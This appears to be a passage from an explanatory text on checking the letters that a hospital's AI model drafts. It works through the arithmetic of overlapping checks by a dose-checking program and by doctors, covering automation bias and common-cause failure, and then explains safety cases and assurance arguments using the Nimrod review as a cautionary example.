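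That assumption can fail even if the doctors read the drafts exactly as before. Suppose wrong doses in a standard form are easy to spot, and the doctors used to catch 135 of those 150. Since they caught 300 faulty drafts in total, they caught only 165 of the other 350. Adding the program then leaves 185 faulty letters, because it mostly stops errors that the doctors would have caught anyway. If instead they caught only 45 of the 150, they caught 255 of the others, and adding the program leaves 95 faulty letters, which is within the tolerance. Both cases have the same overall catch rate of 60%, so the hospital needs a separate rate for each kind of error to tell them apart.

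Overlap like this can make the program useless, but not harmful. Even if the doctors used to catch all 150 of those doses, they would still catch 150 of the other 350, so the hospital would release 200 faulty letters with or without the program. The total would rise above 200 only if the doctors became less careful.

Automation bias is one reason to expect the doctors to be somewhat less careful. Faults also become harder to notice because they are rarer, falling from 5% of the drafts to about 3.6% of those that reach the doctors. The doctors may also misunderstand what the program covers. If they stop checking doses, all 50 unusual phrases get through. Even if they still catch 60% of the 300 wrong narratives, they miss the other 120, and the hospital releases 170 faulty letters.

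The program could also help the doctors catch more of the other errors. If comparing doses takes one of the six minutes they spend on each draft, the program frees about 167 hours a month for reading the narrative. Nobody knows whether the extra time would raise their catch rate to 71%, and the fall to 45% is also an assumption.

The hospital could measure the effect by planting kinds of errors that the program can't catch, telling a random half of the doctors that the program had checked their drafts, and comparing the two halves. With about 170 planted errors in each half, the test would detect a fall in the share of errors caught from 60% to 45% about four times in five. Reading the 340 or so drafts would take about 34 hours, at six minutes each.

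The hospital could instead run the program after the doctor signs. If the layers are independent, the order doesn't change the total. But the doctors would still see the usual number of faults, and every wrong dose the program stopped would be one a doctor had missed. The hospital would learn the doctors' catch rate for wrong doses the program can detect, without planting any. However, the doctors would lose the time that running the program first could have saved them.

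Some errors pass both layers, regardless of which comes first. For example, if a letter copies a mistake from the prescription record, neither layer can catch it by comparing the two. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Those who follow IEC 61508 don't assume that two pieces of backup equipment will fail independently, and one of its methods estimates what share of failures would affect both. The hospital's doctors could reduce that share by checking unusual doses against what they know about the patient and the drug.

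### One argument for the whole system

The hospital now has a proof about some doses, data about the doctors and several guesses about harm. An assurance case combines them in one argument. It starts with a claim about the system in a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence for each. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have used safety cases for decades, and OpenAI called for them in September 2026.

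The hospital's main claim might be that letters drafted by the assistant cause at most 0.5 serious harms a month. It would need at least these supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program accepts a standard dose only if it matches the record | A proof about the comparison, and tests of the code that finds the dose |
| At most 100 faulty letters leave each month | Planted errors and a sample of released letters |
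| At most one faulty letter in 200 causes serious harm | The staff's estimate |
| The staff have thought of the important kinds of fault | Workshops, complaints and past incidents |

The argument connects them by multiplication: 100 letters at a 0.5% chance of harm gives 0.5 harms. The proof supports only the first row, which matters mainly because it helps to keep the second within its limit. If the true chance of harm is 1%, the hospital causes one serious harm a month and the main claim is false, even though the proof is still correct. Another month spent on the proof would therefore strengthen the argument less than better evidence about how often a faulty letter hurts someone.

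An assurance case can also make a weak argument look thorough. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed serious dangers. A hospital that has already bought its assistant could easily make the same mistake. Before the medical director signs, someone with no stake in the purchase should try to show that each claim in the table is false.
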